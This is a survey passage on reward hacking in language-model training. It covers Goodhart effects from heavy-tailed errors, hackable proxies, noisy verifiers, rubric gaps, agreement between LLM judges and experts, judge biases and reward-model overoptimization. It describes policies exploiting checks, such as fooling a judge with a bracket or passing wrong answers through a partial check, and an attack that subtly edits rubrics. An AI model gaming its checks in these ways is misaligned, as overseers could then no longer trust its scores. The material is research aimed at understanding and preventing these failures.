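If errors are normally distributed, one more than five standard deviations above the average turns up about once in 3.5 million answers. Extreme values are much more common under a heavy-tailed distribution, such as that of financial returns, because the probability of exceeding x falls more slowly than any exponential as x grows. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) distinguish a weak Goodhart's law, under which too much optimisation is useless, from a strong one, under which it is harmful. They prove that which one applies depends on the tail of the distribution of the gap between the measure and the goal.

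Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, study how the true value of answers changes when only those scoring above a threshold are kept and the threshold is raised. If the score's errors are independent of true value and have a light enough tail, the expected true value of the remaining answers keeps growing, provided that true value has no upper limit. If the errors have a heavy tail and true value has a much lighter one, the expected true value falls back to the average of all the original answers. For example, suppose one answer in a thousand triggers a fault that adds anything from a hundred to a million points. The highest-scoring of 100,000 answers will be the one with the biggest fault, and practically no better than an answer picked at random.

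Kwa and colleagues prove that a KL penalty, which keeps the policy close to where it started, can fail to prevent this. Suppose the policy learns to give an answer worth ten million points once in every million attempts, which adds 10 points to its average score. If the original policy's chance of scoring above t was 1/t³, a heavy tail, such an answer had a probability of 10⁻²¹, and the KL divergence between the new policy and the original is only about 0.00003. If the chance was e^(−t), a light tail, the divergence is about 10. In the heavy-tailed case, the new policy has a far higher average score but gives almost the same answers as before, so its true value has hardly changed. The proof shows that such policies exist, but not that training will find them.

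Kwa and colleagues also looked for heavy tails in two open reward models. They scored 30,000 strings of random tokens and 16,000 strings written by a chat model. Most of the results looked roughly normal, though one of the tests on random strings was ambiguous. A search for high-scoring strings also found little cause for concern. A policy that produced the best string 1% of the time would have a divergence of about 13 but raise the average reward by only about 0.03. The search covered a tiny fraction of the possible strings, so a more rewarding one may exist.

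If these reward models are typical, heavy tails don't explain the falls in true quality that experiments have found. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the errors depend on the quality of the answer, and they show that this can cause such falls even if the errors are light-tailed and average zero at every level of quality. In their example, true value has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The check is exact for answers above 1 or below −1, but adds an error with a standard deviation of 2 to the middling answers in between. A very good answer scores above 6 only if its true value is above 6, which happens about once in a billion answers. A middling answer needs an error of between 5 and 7, which is far more common. Nearly all the answers that score above 6 are therefore middling, and raising the threshold further never brings their expected true value above 1.

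A score with a fixed maximum can't have a heavy tail, so pass/fail checks and rubrics scored from 0 to 1 avoid this failure, though their errors can still depend on the answer. A maximum can also misrepresent the goal. Kwa and colleagues point out that a trading program with capped rewards and penalties has no incentive to account for huge gains or losses.

### When a proxy can never mislead

In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) look for a guarantee that holds whatever path training takes. They call a proxy unhackable if no switch from one policy to another can raise the expected proxy reward while lowering the expected true reward. In one example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and its owner values all three equally. If the robot always carries out a fixed plan, a reward for the attic and bedroom alone is unhackable, even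 though it ignores the kitchen. A reward for the attic alone is hackable, because cleaning just the attic scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms, which the owner would prefer.

The first reward also becomes hackable if the robot can act at random. Suppose it tosses a coin, cleans the attic on heads and does nothing on tails. On average, it earns a reward of 0.5 and cleans half a room. Cleaning only the kitchen earns a reward of 0 but gets a whole room clean.

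Language models sample their answers from a probability distribution, so even a check that ranks every answer correctly can be hackable. Suppose three answers have true values of 0, 0.9 and 1, and the check scores them 0, 0.6 and 1. A policy that always gives the middle answer scores 0.6 and has a true value of 0.9. A policy that gives the best answer three times out of four and the worst answer otherwise has both a score and a true value of 0.75. Switching from the first policy to the second raises the score and lowers the true value. To prevent this, the check's scores have to reflect the relative gaps between the answers' true values as well as their order.

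Skalse and colleagues prove that this is a general problem. Over the set of all stochastic policies, and unless one of the two rewards is constant, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does. The same is true if only near-optimal policies are considered. But for any finite set of policies, there is always an unhackable proxy that is neither constant nor equivalent to the true reward. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) obtains a guarantee by considering only two policies, a reference policy and the one that is optimal under the repaired reward. This guarantee is much weaker, since training passes through many other policies on the way.

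Under the strict definition, almost every practical check is hackable, so a test suite with one missing case falls into the same category as a reward model that gives flattery high scores. A tiny loss of true value counts the same as a disastrous one. The definition also counts policies with a low score and a high true value, even if training would be very unlikely to find them. Skalse and colleagues give the example of a robot that solves climate change while learning to wash dishes. They stress that a hackable proxy won't necessarily lead to hacking.

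### Random errors in a pass/fail check

Some faulty checks do meet this strict standard. Suppose a check accepts each wrong answer with probability a (the false positive rate) and rejects each right answer with probability b (the false negative rate), whatever else the answer contains. Let R be 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A right answer passes with probability 1 − b and a wrong one with probability a, so

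expected reward = (1 − b)R + a(1 − R) = a + (1 − a − b)R.

Suppose a check passes wrong answers at rate a = 0.1 and fails right answers at rate b = 0.3. A policy that is right 20% of the time gets an average reward of 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.22, and one that is right 50% of the time gets 0.40. The 0.30 gain in accuracy becomes a 0.18 gain in average reward. As long as a + b is below 1, a more accurate policy always gets a higher average reward. At a + b = 1 the check is useless, because right and wrong answers pass equally often. Above 1, training makes the policy worse.

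The smaller signal slows learning. If it shrinks to 60% of its original size and the scores vary as much as before, the trainer needs about 2.8 times as many answers (1/0.6²) to detect the same improvement.

When the rates are known, Cai and colleagues undo the shrinkage by replacing the observed reward r with

corrected reward = (r − a) / (1 − a − b).

In the example, a pass becomes 1.5 and a fail becomes about −0.17. A right answer passes 70% of the time, so its average corrected reward is 0.7 × 1.5 − 0.3 × 0.17, which is 1. A wrong answer passes 10% of the time and averages 0. But if a + b is close to 1, the division produces very large rewards and penalties, which make training unstable. Group Relative Policy Optimization also cancels the correction when it normalizes the scores, because the correction only shifts and rescales them. Cai and colleagues therefore apply the corrected values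 after that step.

Their second method needs only the false negative rate, b. It gives accepted answers a weight of b and rejected ones b − 1, or 0.3 and −0.7 in the example. Right answers then get an average weight of 0.7 × 0.3 − 0.3 × 0.7 = 0, and wrong ones get 0.1 × 0.3 − 0.9 × 0.7 = −0.6. Making wrong answers less likely makes right ones more likely, so on average the policy moves in the correct direction. To estimate b, Cai and colleagues have a small language model recheck a random sample of rejected answers.

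Both methods assume that the error rates don't depend on what the answer contains. The rates can differ between prompts without reversing the signal, as long as a + b stays below 1 on each prompt, although prompts with noisier checks will count for less. Errors that depend on the answer's wording aren't random, so they can teach the policy to favour one wording over another. For example, an answer matcher that always rejects "0.27 g" in favour of "270 mg" teaches the policy to write milligrams, which does little harm in this case.

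### Errors that training can seek out

A check can have a low average error rate and still be useless on one kind of answer. For the earlier check that accepts any answer ending in "as required", a averages 0.01, so the formula for random errors predicts a barely noticeable loss of signal. But among answers that end in the phrase, a is 1 and b is 0, so the check can't distinguish correct answers from wrong ones.

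Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, work out when this kind of training lowers correctness. They assume a fixed pass/fail check that accepts every right answer and also some wrong ones, and a policy that always moves in the direction that increases acceptance fastest. Let p be the share of answers that the check accepts, and q the share of accepted answers that are wrong. The share of all answers that are correct is then p(1 − q). Suppose p rises from 40% to 50%. If q rises from 10% to 20%, correct answers increase from 36% to 40% of the total. If q rises to 40%, they fall to 30%. At any moment, correctness falls while the reward rises if

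p × (rate of increase of q) > (1 − q) × (rate of increase of p).

The left side is the correctness lost because more of the accepted answers are wrong, and the right side is the correctness gained because the check accepts more answers.

Two effects determine whether q grows. First, when more of the accepted answers are wrong, each update reinforces wrong answers more, so a higher q tends to raise q further. The second effect depends on what right answers and accepted errors have in common. For example, correct programs usually print their results in the format that the tests expect, and programs that just list the expected outputs may do so even more reliably. Learning the format then helps the programs that list outputs more than the correct ones. But if learning to solve the problem makes listing outputs less likely, the second effect works against the first and can make q fall.

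In a small simulation by Moya and colleagues, correctness rose when 10% of accepted answers were wrong at the start. When the share was 30%, it rose and then fell, and at 50% it fell throughout. They also trained a language model to replace digits in a sequence, using a check that covered only the last two. Each prompt contained a hint with the right final digits and wrong earlier ones. After training, 99.4% of answers to new prompts passed the check, but only 2.2% were correct. The researchers had first taught the model to copy the hint, so the experiment shows that the failure can be nearly complete but doesn't measure how often it occurs.

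They also prove that nobody can detect the problem from the training record alone. The record contains the prompts, the answers and the check's verdicts, and it would look the same if every accepted answer were right. A penalty calculated only from the policy and the check, such as a KL penalty, can't guarantee fewer accepted errors without also losing right answers. A person who reads the answers can do better because they bring outside knowledge of what is correct. Moya and colleagues supplied the true verdict on a quarter of accepted answers and used those verdicts to steer each update away from the known errors. Correctness on new prompts reached 95.2%.

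### What a finite rubric can miss

A rubric may fail because it omits a criterion. *CARMO* (Gupta, Shandilya and colleagues, 2024) proves that for any finite set of criteria, some true objective is uncorrelated with every weighted sum of them. For that objective, the rubric predicts quality no better than giving every answer the same score.

For example, suppose a rubric for business emails awards points for a formal greeting and a formal sign-off, but readers only care whether the two match. If all four combinations are equally common, the two match in half of the emails with a formal greeting and half of those without one. The same is true of the sign-off, so no weighting of the two criteria makes the score correlate with what readers care about. Adding a criterion that the two should match solves this case, but some other objective will be uncorrelated with all three criteria.

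The proof treats each criterion as a direction in a space with one dimension for every possible answer. Because the number of criteria is finite, at least one direction is perpendicular to all of them if there are enough possible answers. The proof uses that direction as the true objective.

This is a worst case, because the objective in the proof is chosen after the criteria are fixed, whereas people who write a rubric normally have an objective in mind. The theorem also covers only weighted sums, so a judge that reads both email criteria and gives a single rating could take into account whether they match. Gupta and colleagues present the theorem as insight into possible failures, not as a refutation of fixed rubrics in practice.

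They use the theorem to argue for writing new criteria for each prompt, and Chen and colleagues cite it for the same purpose in their survey. New criteria can fit a prompt better, but a system that writes a new rubric each time still gives each answer a single score, as does a reward model. The theorem applies to that score too, since a single score is a finite set with one member. The theorem is therefore no reason to trust a reward model over a rubric, or an adaptive rubric over a fixed one.

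A score that is uncorrelated with the true objective is also less dangerous than one that conflicts with it. For a single prompt, gently optimising an uncorrelated score leaves the true objective roughly unchanged. More harm is possible when the criteria compete with something the rubric omits. For example, in a 200-word reply, every sentence that earns rubric points takes up space that could have gone to a warning. Skalse and colleagues cite a proof by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell that optimising a proxy with missing features can drive true value arbitrarily low. The proof assumes that each feature has diminishing returns and that each further improvement in one feature reduces the others by a growing amount.

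### Errors among the best-scoring answers

The harm from a scoring error also depends on how high the answer scores. Under a KL penalty of strength β, the best policy multiplies the original probability of an answer with score r by a factor proportional to exp(r/β). If the original model's scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and β is 0.1, the top tenth of answers by score makes up 63% of the trained policy's output. The bottom tenth makes up less than 0.01%, so errors there have almost no effect.

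Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, turn this into a formula for the true quality of the trained policy. They assume that the original policy's answers are spread evenly over true qualities from 0 to 1, and that the check may shuffle the scores but leaves their overall distribution unchanged. The divergence then depends only on β, so different kinds of error can be compared at the same distance from the original policy. Applying the formula to three checks gives these averages, compared with 0.50 before training:

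| Check | β = 1 | β = 0.2 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranks every answer correctly | 0.58 | 0.81 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| Reverses the order of the worse half | 0.57 | 0.79 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| Reverses the order of the better half | 0.56 | 0.63 | 0.60 | 0.55 |

Quality barely falls when the check reverses the order of the worse half of answers. When it reverses the better half, quality improves at first and then declines as optimisation gets stronger (smaller β), even though the check still separates the two halves correctly. Zhang and colleagues calculate that, under moderate optimisation, a check that ranks only the best 10% of answers correctly can perform almost as well as a perfect one.

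Their model assumes that the score depends only on true quality, so it leaves out an important kind of error, where a check scores the longer of two equally good answers higher. The model also excludes ties, which are common with rubrics. If two answers meet every criterion, both get full marks, and the scores don't steer training towards the better one.

The original policy rarely writes excellent answers, so developers have the fewest examples of the answers on which errors do the most harm. They can take examples from a stronger model, but Zhang and colleagues warn that a reward model trained on those may learn superficial features of the stronger model's writing instead of what makes its answers good. Zhang and colleagues propose using such examples to write rubrics, by comparing two excellent answers and adding a criterion for whatever makes one better.

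## How often checks agree with the truth or with experts

The theory assumes a check's error rates are known. To measure them, researchers collect a fixed set of answers, have people decide which are right or better, and count how often the check agrees. People can usually determine which answers are right on verifiable tasks, but they often disagree on open-ended ones, so the same verdict can match one expert's judgment and contradict another's.

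### Tests that let wrong programs through

HumanEval, a set of 164 programming exercises that OpenAI published in 2021, came with a handful of tests per exercise. In *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?*, Liu, Xia and colleagues (2023) built a tool called EvalPlus and used it to generate about 80 times as many tests. GPT-4's share of solved exercises fell from 88% to 76%, so about one in seven of its programs that had passed the original tests was wrong.

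The false positive rate, the share of wrong programs that passed the original tests, was much higher than one in seven. If the larger test suite is right about every program, 24% of GPT-4's programs were wrong, and half of those passed the original tests. The rate may be even higher, because the added tests can also miss mistakes. Adding tests can't reveal false negatives, since a correct program that fails one of the original tests will still fail it.

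### Judges that have the reference answer

*VerifyBench* (Yan, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) tested checks that compare an answer with a reference. The researchers collected questions from 41 sources and answers from 22 language models, and at least two people marked each answer considered for the final set. That set has 1,000 questions, each with one right and one wrong answer, divided equally among numbers, mathematical expressions, multiple-choice answers and short texts.

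The researchers also built a harder set. They had five language models judge answers from a pool of about 1.45 million, then sampled from the answers on which the models split three to two. People marked the sample and removed unsuitable items, which left 1,000 answers, 709 of them wrong. The table gives the share of verdicts that matched the human marks.

| Check | Standard set | Hard set |
|---|---|---|
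| Reject every answer | 50% | 71% |
| Math-Verify (fixed rules) | 67% | 76% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 73% | 43% |
| GPT-4o | 93% | 73% |
| Qwen3-32B | 96% | 72% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 96% | 88% |

On the hard set, GPT-4o did barely better than a check that rejects everything. The paper's text gives 72.4% as the best result on this set, but its results table lists 87.9% for gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI. Results on the hard set exaggerate how often judges fail in ordinary use, because the set contains only answers that at least two of the five judges had misjudged.

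Math-Verify, Hugging Face's rule-based matcher, correctly classified 86% of the numeric answers in the standard set but only 52% of the short text answers, which is little better than guessing. It probably scored higher on the hard set because a larger share of the answers there were wrong, and a matcher normally rejects answers it can't interpret. The language models made different mistakes, often rejecting a correct list of values because its order differed from the reference, or a correct expression because it wasn't simplified.

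When Yan and colleagues retested twelve judges without the reference answers, the accuracy of eleven fell by 6 to 19 points. Qwen3-32B's fell from 96% to 79%. Most of these judges can therefore compare two answers much more reliably than they can work out which one is right.

### Marking one criterion at a time

A rubric breaks the comparison into smaller questions, but a judge still has to answer each one. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) tested judges on single criteria for research reports and for coding work by AI agents. It measured balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy on criteria the answer meets and on criteria it doesn't, so that guessing scores 50%. GPT-5.4 averaged 91% in one area and 89% in the other. In the same order, gpt-oss-120b averaged 89% and 77%. The small Llama-3.1-8B averaged only 62% in the area where the other two did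 worse.

Small error rates add up over a long rubric. If a judge is right about each of 12 criteria 90% of the time and its errors are independent, it marks the whole rubric correctly only 28% of the time. Most of the scores will be close to the right one, but when a training program compares eight similar answers, the judge's mistakes may decide their ranking.

Some of these mistakes are avoidable. In *RubricEval* (2026), which covers instructions with explicit requirements, GPT-4o correctly judged 67% of the criteria about form and 61% of those about order. A program could check many of these exactly. Other criteria, such as whether an answer stays in character, have no clear boundary that a program or a judge could apply.

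A judge can also mark many criteria plausibly but miss the most important error. *SoK* (2026), a review of research on grading legal answers, describes a Polish study of the exam for a public-procurement appeals board. A language model received the examiners' criteria and the correct legal analysis, and gave three model-written judgments between 85 and 90 out of 100. The examiners had failed all three for fundamental errors, scoring them between 8 and 37.

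### HealthBench and the disagreements of doctors

The best-known test of rubric grading against experts is HealthBench, a benchmark of health conversations that OpenAI published in 2025. A model answers the last message in each conversation, and a language model grades the answer against criteria from doctors. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026), which used these criteria to assess Google's AI-written search summaries, describes the rubrics for 3,474 answers. The rubrics had a median of 12 criteria each and 41,180 in total. About 70% of the criteria described something the answer should contain, and the rest something it should avoid. Doctors wrote 85% of them, each to fit a single conversation, and the other 15% came from a shared set of 34 "consensus" criteria.

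OpenAI tested its grader, GPT-4.1, only on the consensus criteria, so the data don't show how well it handles the criteria written for single conversations, which make up most of the rubrics. In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) reanalysed the public data, in which 186 doctors gave 60,896 verdicts on 29,511 cases, each combining a conversation, an answer and one criterion.

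As a grader, GPT-4.1 had a macro F1 of 0.709 when its verdicts were compared with doctors'. The F1 for "met" combines the share of the grader's "met" verdicts that doctors agreed with and the share of the doctors' "met" verdicts that the grader matched. Macro F1 averages this with the F1 for "not met". A grader that always answered "met" would agree with the doctors 77% of the time, but its macro F1 would be only 0.44.

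Borgohain and Mariathas report that OpenAI found agreement of 55% to 75%, both between doctors and between the model and doctors. In *JHealthBench-L* (2026), a Japanese adaptation of HealthBench, the English-language graders agreed with doctors slightly less than doctors agreed with one another, with F1 scores of about 0.67 and 0.73 on 52 cases from the public HealthBench data.

The Japanese project also had two doctors mark the same answers. They agreed on 75.6% of 911 criteria, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.51, about halfway between the agreement expected by chance (0) and perfect agreement (1). Their total scores for the same answer differed by 0.235 on average, on a scale with a maximum of 1. Two models whose scores differ by much less than that could easily swap ranks if a different doctor marked a single case.

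Borgohain and Mariathas found that little of this disagreement came from some doctors being stricter than others. The identity of the doctor explained only 2.4% of the variation in verdicts, and the choice of criterion explained 15.8%. The remaining 81.8% depended on the particular case or on chance. Doctors split on 22.5% of cases, more often when the answer was neither clearly good nor clearly bad. Compared with cases without uncertainty, missing context or an ambiguous question multiplied the odds of a split by about 2.5, while real medical uncertainty made no measurable difference. Better-written cases might reduce disagreement somewhat, although missing information explained only about 3% of the variation.

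Newer judges don't always match doctors. In *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI*, Buckley, Kanjee and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5 the published rubrics for five clinical tasks. The table shows how often two doctors agreed on a score and how often the best of the three judges agreed with the doctors.

| Task | Two doctors | Best judge |
|---|---|---|
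| Case conferences from a medical journal (NEJM CPCs) | 92% | 87% (GPT-5) |
| Written clinical reasoning (NEJM Healer) | 77% | 82% (Claude) |
| Emergency patients at a Boston hospital | 88% | 91% (Claude) |
| Landmark Diagnostic Cases | 67% | 68% (Gemini) |
| Grey Matters Management Cases | 95% | 84% (Claude) |

A judge can agree with doctors more often than they agree with each other without being a better doctor. Suppose each doctor gives the usual verdict on a yes-or-no question 87% of the time, and the doctors depart from it independently of each other. Two doctors then agree 77% of the time. A judge that always gives the usual verdict agrees with each doctor 87% of the time, only because it is more consistent than they are.

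Choosing the best judge for each task also hides how much the judges differ. On the Landmark cases, which use a 19-point rubric, Claude and GPT-5 agreed with the doctors only 28% to 30% of the time. Gemini and the doctors both gave these answers an average of 74% of the available marks, while GPT-5 gave 59% and Claude 57%. Strictness also varied by task. Claude was harsher than the doctors on the case conferences and more generous on the emergency patients.

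Buckley and colleagues then fine-tuned a smaller open model on doctors' scores. Training on 93 scored answers from just two Landmark cases raised its agreement with doctors from 46% to 61%. Putting examples in the prompt was less reliable, and on the written reasoning task it lowered agreement from 76% to 67%. Fine-tuning on one panel's scores also teaches the judge that panel's habits, including any leniency.

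Correlations can also be low simply because most scores are similar. In *DischargeBench* (2026), which tests how well models explain hospital discharge instructions to simulated patients, three judges' ratings of conversation quality correlated at less than 0.3 with doctors' ratings. All the raters gave most conversations a 4 or 5, so they agreed on the general level but not on which conversations were better. A judge like this could confirm that a model is adequate but would be of little use in training it to improve.

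Even perfect agreement with doctors wouldn't show that a rubric measures clinical reasoning. When Buckley and colleagues gave GPT-5 only the first 50 tokens (roughly 40 words) of each case, it still earned at least 80% of the available marks on all four Landmark cases and on four of five management questions. They suggest that the rubrics may reward good guesses.

### Rubrics that models write

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *RubricBench*, tested how much accuracy judges lose when language models write the rubrics instead of people. They collected 1,147 pairs of answers in which people had already chosen the better answer. Annotators wrote a rubric for each request without seeing the answers. Seven language models then judged the pairs without a rubric, with a rubric they wrote themselves, and with the annotators' rubric.

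GPT-5.1 agreed with the human choice 51.5% of the time without a rubric, 54.6% with a rubric it wrote and 82.9% with the human rubric. In their survey, Chen and colleagues put the average gain from using human rubrics instead of model-written ones at 27%. The gains for the seven judges range from 22 to 28 percentage points and average 26.

One request in the set was "120000 for 30 year what will be the savings". The human rubric checked whether the answer pointed out that the interest rate was missing. The model-written rubric checked the calculation instead, so it favoured an answer that assumed a rate of 3% over one that asked for the rate. Longer lists of criteria didn't solve the problem, since three of the rubric-writing methods averaged more than 13 criteria per request but still missed between 46% and 60% of what the human rubrics contained.

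The researchers chose pairs that were hard to judge. In some, the worse answer was at least 1.5 times as long as the better one, had better formatting or sounded more confident. Others had complicated instructions or faulty reasoning. The 26-point gain therefore doesn't estimate how much human rubrics would help on ordinary requests. Even with the human rubrics, the judges chose the wrong answer in 15% to 27% of pairs. One judge noted that an answer failed an essential requirement but chose it anyway because its explanation was better.

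A bad rubric can be worse than none. In *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling*, Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o judge 350 pairs of answers from JudgeBench, a set of difficult questions in areas such as mathematics and coding. They also used PPE, a collection of about 10,000 human choices between chatbot answers. GPT-4o also wrote the rubrics.

| Rubric | JudgeBench | PPE |
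|---|---|---|
| None | 55.6% | 67.1% |
| Written from the request alone | 42.9% | 55.2% |
| Written with sample answers in view | 66.8% | 64.7% |
| Refined | 73.3% | 73.7% |

The often-quoted fall from 55.6% to 42.9% therefore applies only to rubrics that the model wrote without seeing answers. Such criteria are often too general to separate two competent answers. For example, "shows its working" doesn't help if both answers do so but one contains an arithmetic mistake. When the model saw sample answers before writing its rubrics, they helped on JudgeBench but slightly reduced accuracy on PPE.

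Shen and colleagues refined the rubrics using eight sample answers. They split any criterion that more than two of the answers met into narrower ones. They also removed criteria that favoured a weaker model's answers over a stronger one's, and gave overlapping criteria less weight. The removal step assumes that the stronger model writes the better answer, so it may discard a criterion on which the weaker model is better.

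*Support Vector Rubrics* (2026) later nearly closed the gap with human rubrics that RubricBench had found. It selects criteria that distinguish between similar answers, which cut the gap from 24.1 points to 0.3 with the same judge. On safety questions, it still scored 83.8% against 92.5% for human rubrics, which better captured when an answer should refuse or include a warning.

People don't always write better rubrics than language models do. In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026), annotators compared three kinds of rubric for long research questions. Human-written rubrics won 28% of their comparisons, ordinary model-written ones 40%, and those from the paper's own method 70%. *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation* (2026) used rubrics from clinicians and language models to rank the same computer-generated medical notes. In four early experiments, clinicians' rankings agreed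 more with one another than with the model's. In three later ones, the model's rankings agreed with clinicians' at least as well as clinicians' agreed with one another. The model's rubrics had improved, but the notes had also become more alike in quality, which made them harder to rank.

### Scoring against comparing

Experts can also compare two answers directly instead of filling in a rubric. *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) had 51 lawyers use both methods, though no lawyer used both on the same task. For each of 30 legal tasks, the researchers had Claude Opus 4.6 write answers at three quality levels by asking for more or less depth, precision, completeness and similar qualities. They then tested how well each method recovered the intended order.

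Rankings from comparisons had an average correlation of 0.908 with the intended order, while rankings from rubric scores averaged only 0.150. There were three levels to rank, so swapping two neighbouring levels lowers a task's correlation from 1 to 0.5. The correlations also pool many verdicts. In a single comparison, lawyers preferred the higher-level answer 66.9% of the time, while their rubric scores put it ahead 54.2% of the time, counting ties as half.

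Pooling makes this 13-point difference much larger. Each pair of levels had about 17 comparisons. If each comparison were independently right 67% of the time, the majority would be right about 93% of the time, compared with only about 64% if each were right 54% of the time. The gap between 0.908 and 0.150 therefore applies to a panel of lawyers, and comparison has a much smaller advantage with a single lawyer.

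Length explains part of that advantage too. The better answers were usually longer, so Yang and colleagues regenerated the worse answer in 300 comparisons to reverse which one was longer, then had lawyers repeat those comparisons. They estimate that about 66% of the above-chance preference for better answers was associated with length. If the same were true of all the comparisons, removing the effect of length would leave a success rate of about 56%, close to that of the rubrics. But a thorough legal analysis may need more words, so this adjustment could also remove some real quality.

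*SoK* also objects that Yang and colleagues improved every aspect of quality together, whereas real legal answers often differ in which issues they cover, and rubrics are designed to detect that. In a separate study of US law exams that *SoK* describes, a judge that compared answers with the rubric in view did as well as one that scored each answer separately. Comparisons take a median of 1.9 minutes, against 4.7 for a rubric, but they don't show a developer what to fix.

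### Biases in judges and human raters

Average accuracy can hide errors that are all in the same direction. To isolate a bias, researchers change one feature that shouldn't matter and see whether the verdict changes.

The order of the answers is the easiest feature to change. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 compare pairs of similar answers in both orders. It gave the same verdict both times for only 65% of the pairs, and usually chose whichever answer came first in the rest. Newer judges may be more consistent, and pairs with a clearer difference would cause fewer reversals. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) still runs every comparison in both orders and averages the results. If a judge chooses the first answer each time, the average is a tie, which cancels the advantage of position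 but doesn't show which answer is better.

Length is harder to isolate, because a longer answer may contain more useful information. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) used a statistical model to estimate which answer a judge would have preferred if both had been the same length. This adjustment raised the correlation between the judge's ranking of chatbots and a ranking from human votes from 0.94 to 0.98. But people can also favour long answers, so closer agreement with their votes doesn't prove that the effect of length is gone.

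RubricBench selected its pairs partly by confident tone, attractive formatting and length. Without a rubric, the seven judges it tested agreed with people between 39% and 57% of the time, and three conventional reward models between 47% and 50%. These figures show that the checks fail when appearance and substance conflict, but they don't measure the effect of tone alone because the set combines several difficulties. To measure that effect, a researcher could remove the hedging words from an answer without changing its claims, then compare the scores of the two versions.

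Sycophancy means favouring answers that agree with the user. A researcher can measure it by adding an opinion to the question, such as "I'm fairly sure the answer is 12", and leaving the answers unchanged. A sycophantic judge will score "12" higher when the opinion is added, even if 12 is wrong.

Own-family preference is a judge's tendency to favour answers from its own model or related ones. Those answers may be better, so testing for the preference requires an independent standard, such as doctors' scores for the same answers. Buckley and colleagues tested Claude, Gemini and GPT-5 on four clinical tasks and found no systematic preference, but Chen and colleagues list it among the biases that persist when developers rewrite the judge's prompt. One possible explanation is that judges show less of this preference when they follow explicit rubrics than when they are asked generally which answer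 is better, though neither source tests this.

Some of these biases come from people. The lawyers in JudgmentBench favoured longer answers, and a reward model trained on their choices would probably learn to do the same. It could also learn to favour flattery or confidence, because people often can't check a claim and have to rely on how it sounds. More data from the same raters would make the reward model a more accurate copy of their preferences, including the mistaken ones. When a reward model scores each answer separately, the order of the answers can't affect the score directly, although it may have influenced the people who supplied the training data. A judge's preference for answers from its own model family doesn't come directly from human raters.

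Averaging over more raters brings the result closer to the right verdict when their disagreements are accidental, but it doesn't resolve differences in what they want. In JudgmentBench, a lawyer's choice matched the majority of the other lawyers 66.2% of the time. If half the lawyers want a cautious memo and half want a decisive one, a larger panel will only give a more precise estimate of that split.

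### What an error rate means in use

The chance that a passing answer is right depends on both the accuracy of the check and the share of all answers that are right. Suppose a check accepts 5% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of right ones. On a fairly easy problem, where 30% of answers are right, 1,000 answers include 300 right ones, of which 270 pass, and 700 wrong ones, of which 35 pass. So 270 of the 305 passing answers, or 89%, are right.

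On a hard problem, only 1% of answers may be right. If a check passes 90% of right answers and 5% of wrong ones, then out of 10,000 answers, 90 right ones and 495 wrong ones pass. Only about 15% of the answers that pass are right. To raise this to 90%, the check would have to accept no more than about 0.1% of wrong answers.

VerifyBench contains equal numbers of right and wrong answers, so an accuracy of 96% there doesn't mean that 96% of accepted answers will be right elsewhere. If a check with that accuracy accepts wrong answers as often as it rejects right ones on VerifyBench, only 20% of the answers it accepts on the hard problem would be right. To use a check on hard problems, a developer needs to know its false positive rate on those problems. Measuring a rate as low as 0.1% requires marking many wrong answers.

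### Fixed answers and changing policies

All these measurements use answers from models that weren't being trained against the check under test. If none of 2,000 ordinary answers triggers a particular fault in the check, the fault could still affect up to about 0.15% of such answers, at the 95% confidence level. Training against the check could then make that rare fault common, as with the earlier check that accepts any answer ending in "as required".

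A change to the rubric can be just as hard to notice. Chen and colleagues describe an attack that makes small, natural-looking edits to a judge's rubric. The edits reduced the judge's accuracy in a chosen subject by up to 27.9% while its performance on the benchmark held steady.

A judge's accuracy on a fixed set gives some indication of how well it will work in training. When Yan and colleagues trained a small model on mathematics with different judges, the judges that did well on VerifyBench improved the model more, and weak judges sometimes made it worse. But Huang and colleagues' judge became more accurate on a fixed set after tuning, and a policy still learned to fool it with a single bracket. To find out how far a policy can exploit a check, researchers have to train a policy against that check and score its answers by a separate standard.

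## Experiments that train against preference models with the true standard held back

Researchers usually use a large model as the separate standard, instead of asking people to read the policy's answers at every stage of training and judge whether they are still improving. The changes between stages are small, so people would have to make a great many judgements to detect them, and testing several reward models would multiply that number.

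A strong model serves as the gold standard and labels the answer it scores higher in each pair. A weaker model, the proxy, learns to predict those labels. The researchers then optimise a policy using only the proxy's scores. At regular intervals, they score the policy's answers with the gold standard to see when the two scores diverge and how much quality the policy then loses.

### The original experiment

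Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton of OpenAI introduced this design in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Their gold standard was a reward model with 6 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), which the company had built for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers to a broad range of written instructions. The answer with the higher gold score was always labelled as better, so the labels contained no noise. The researchers trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of these pairs and kept the rest for testing.

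They optimised a policy of 1.2 billion parameters with best-of-n selection, using up to 60,000 answers per prompt, and separately with reinforcement learning. The reinforcement learning used Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), an older relative of Group Relative Policy Optimization that also changes the policy in many small steps. With both methods, the proxy's average score kept rising, while the gold score rose, levelled off and then fell.

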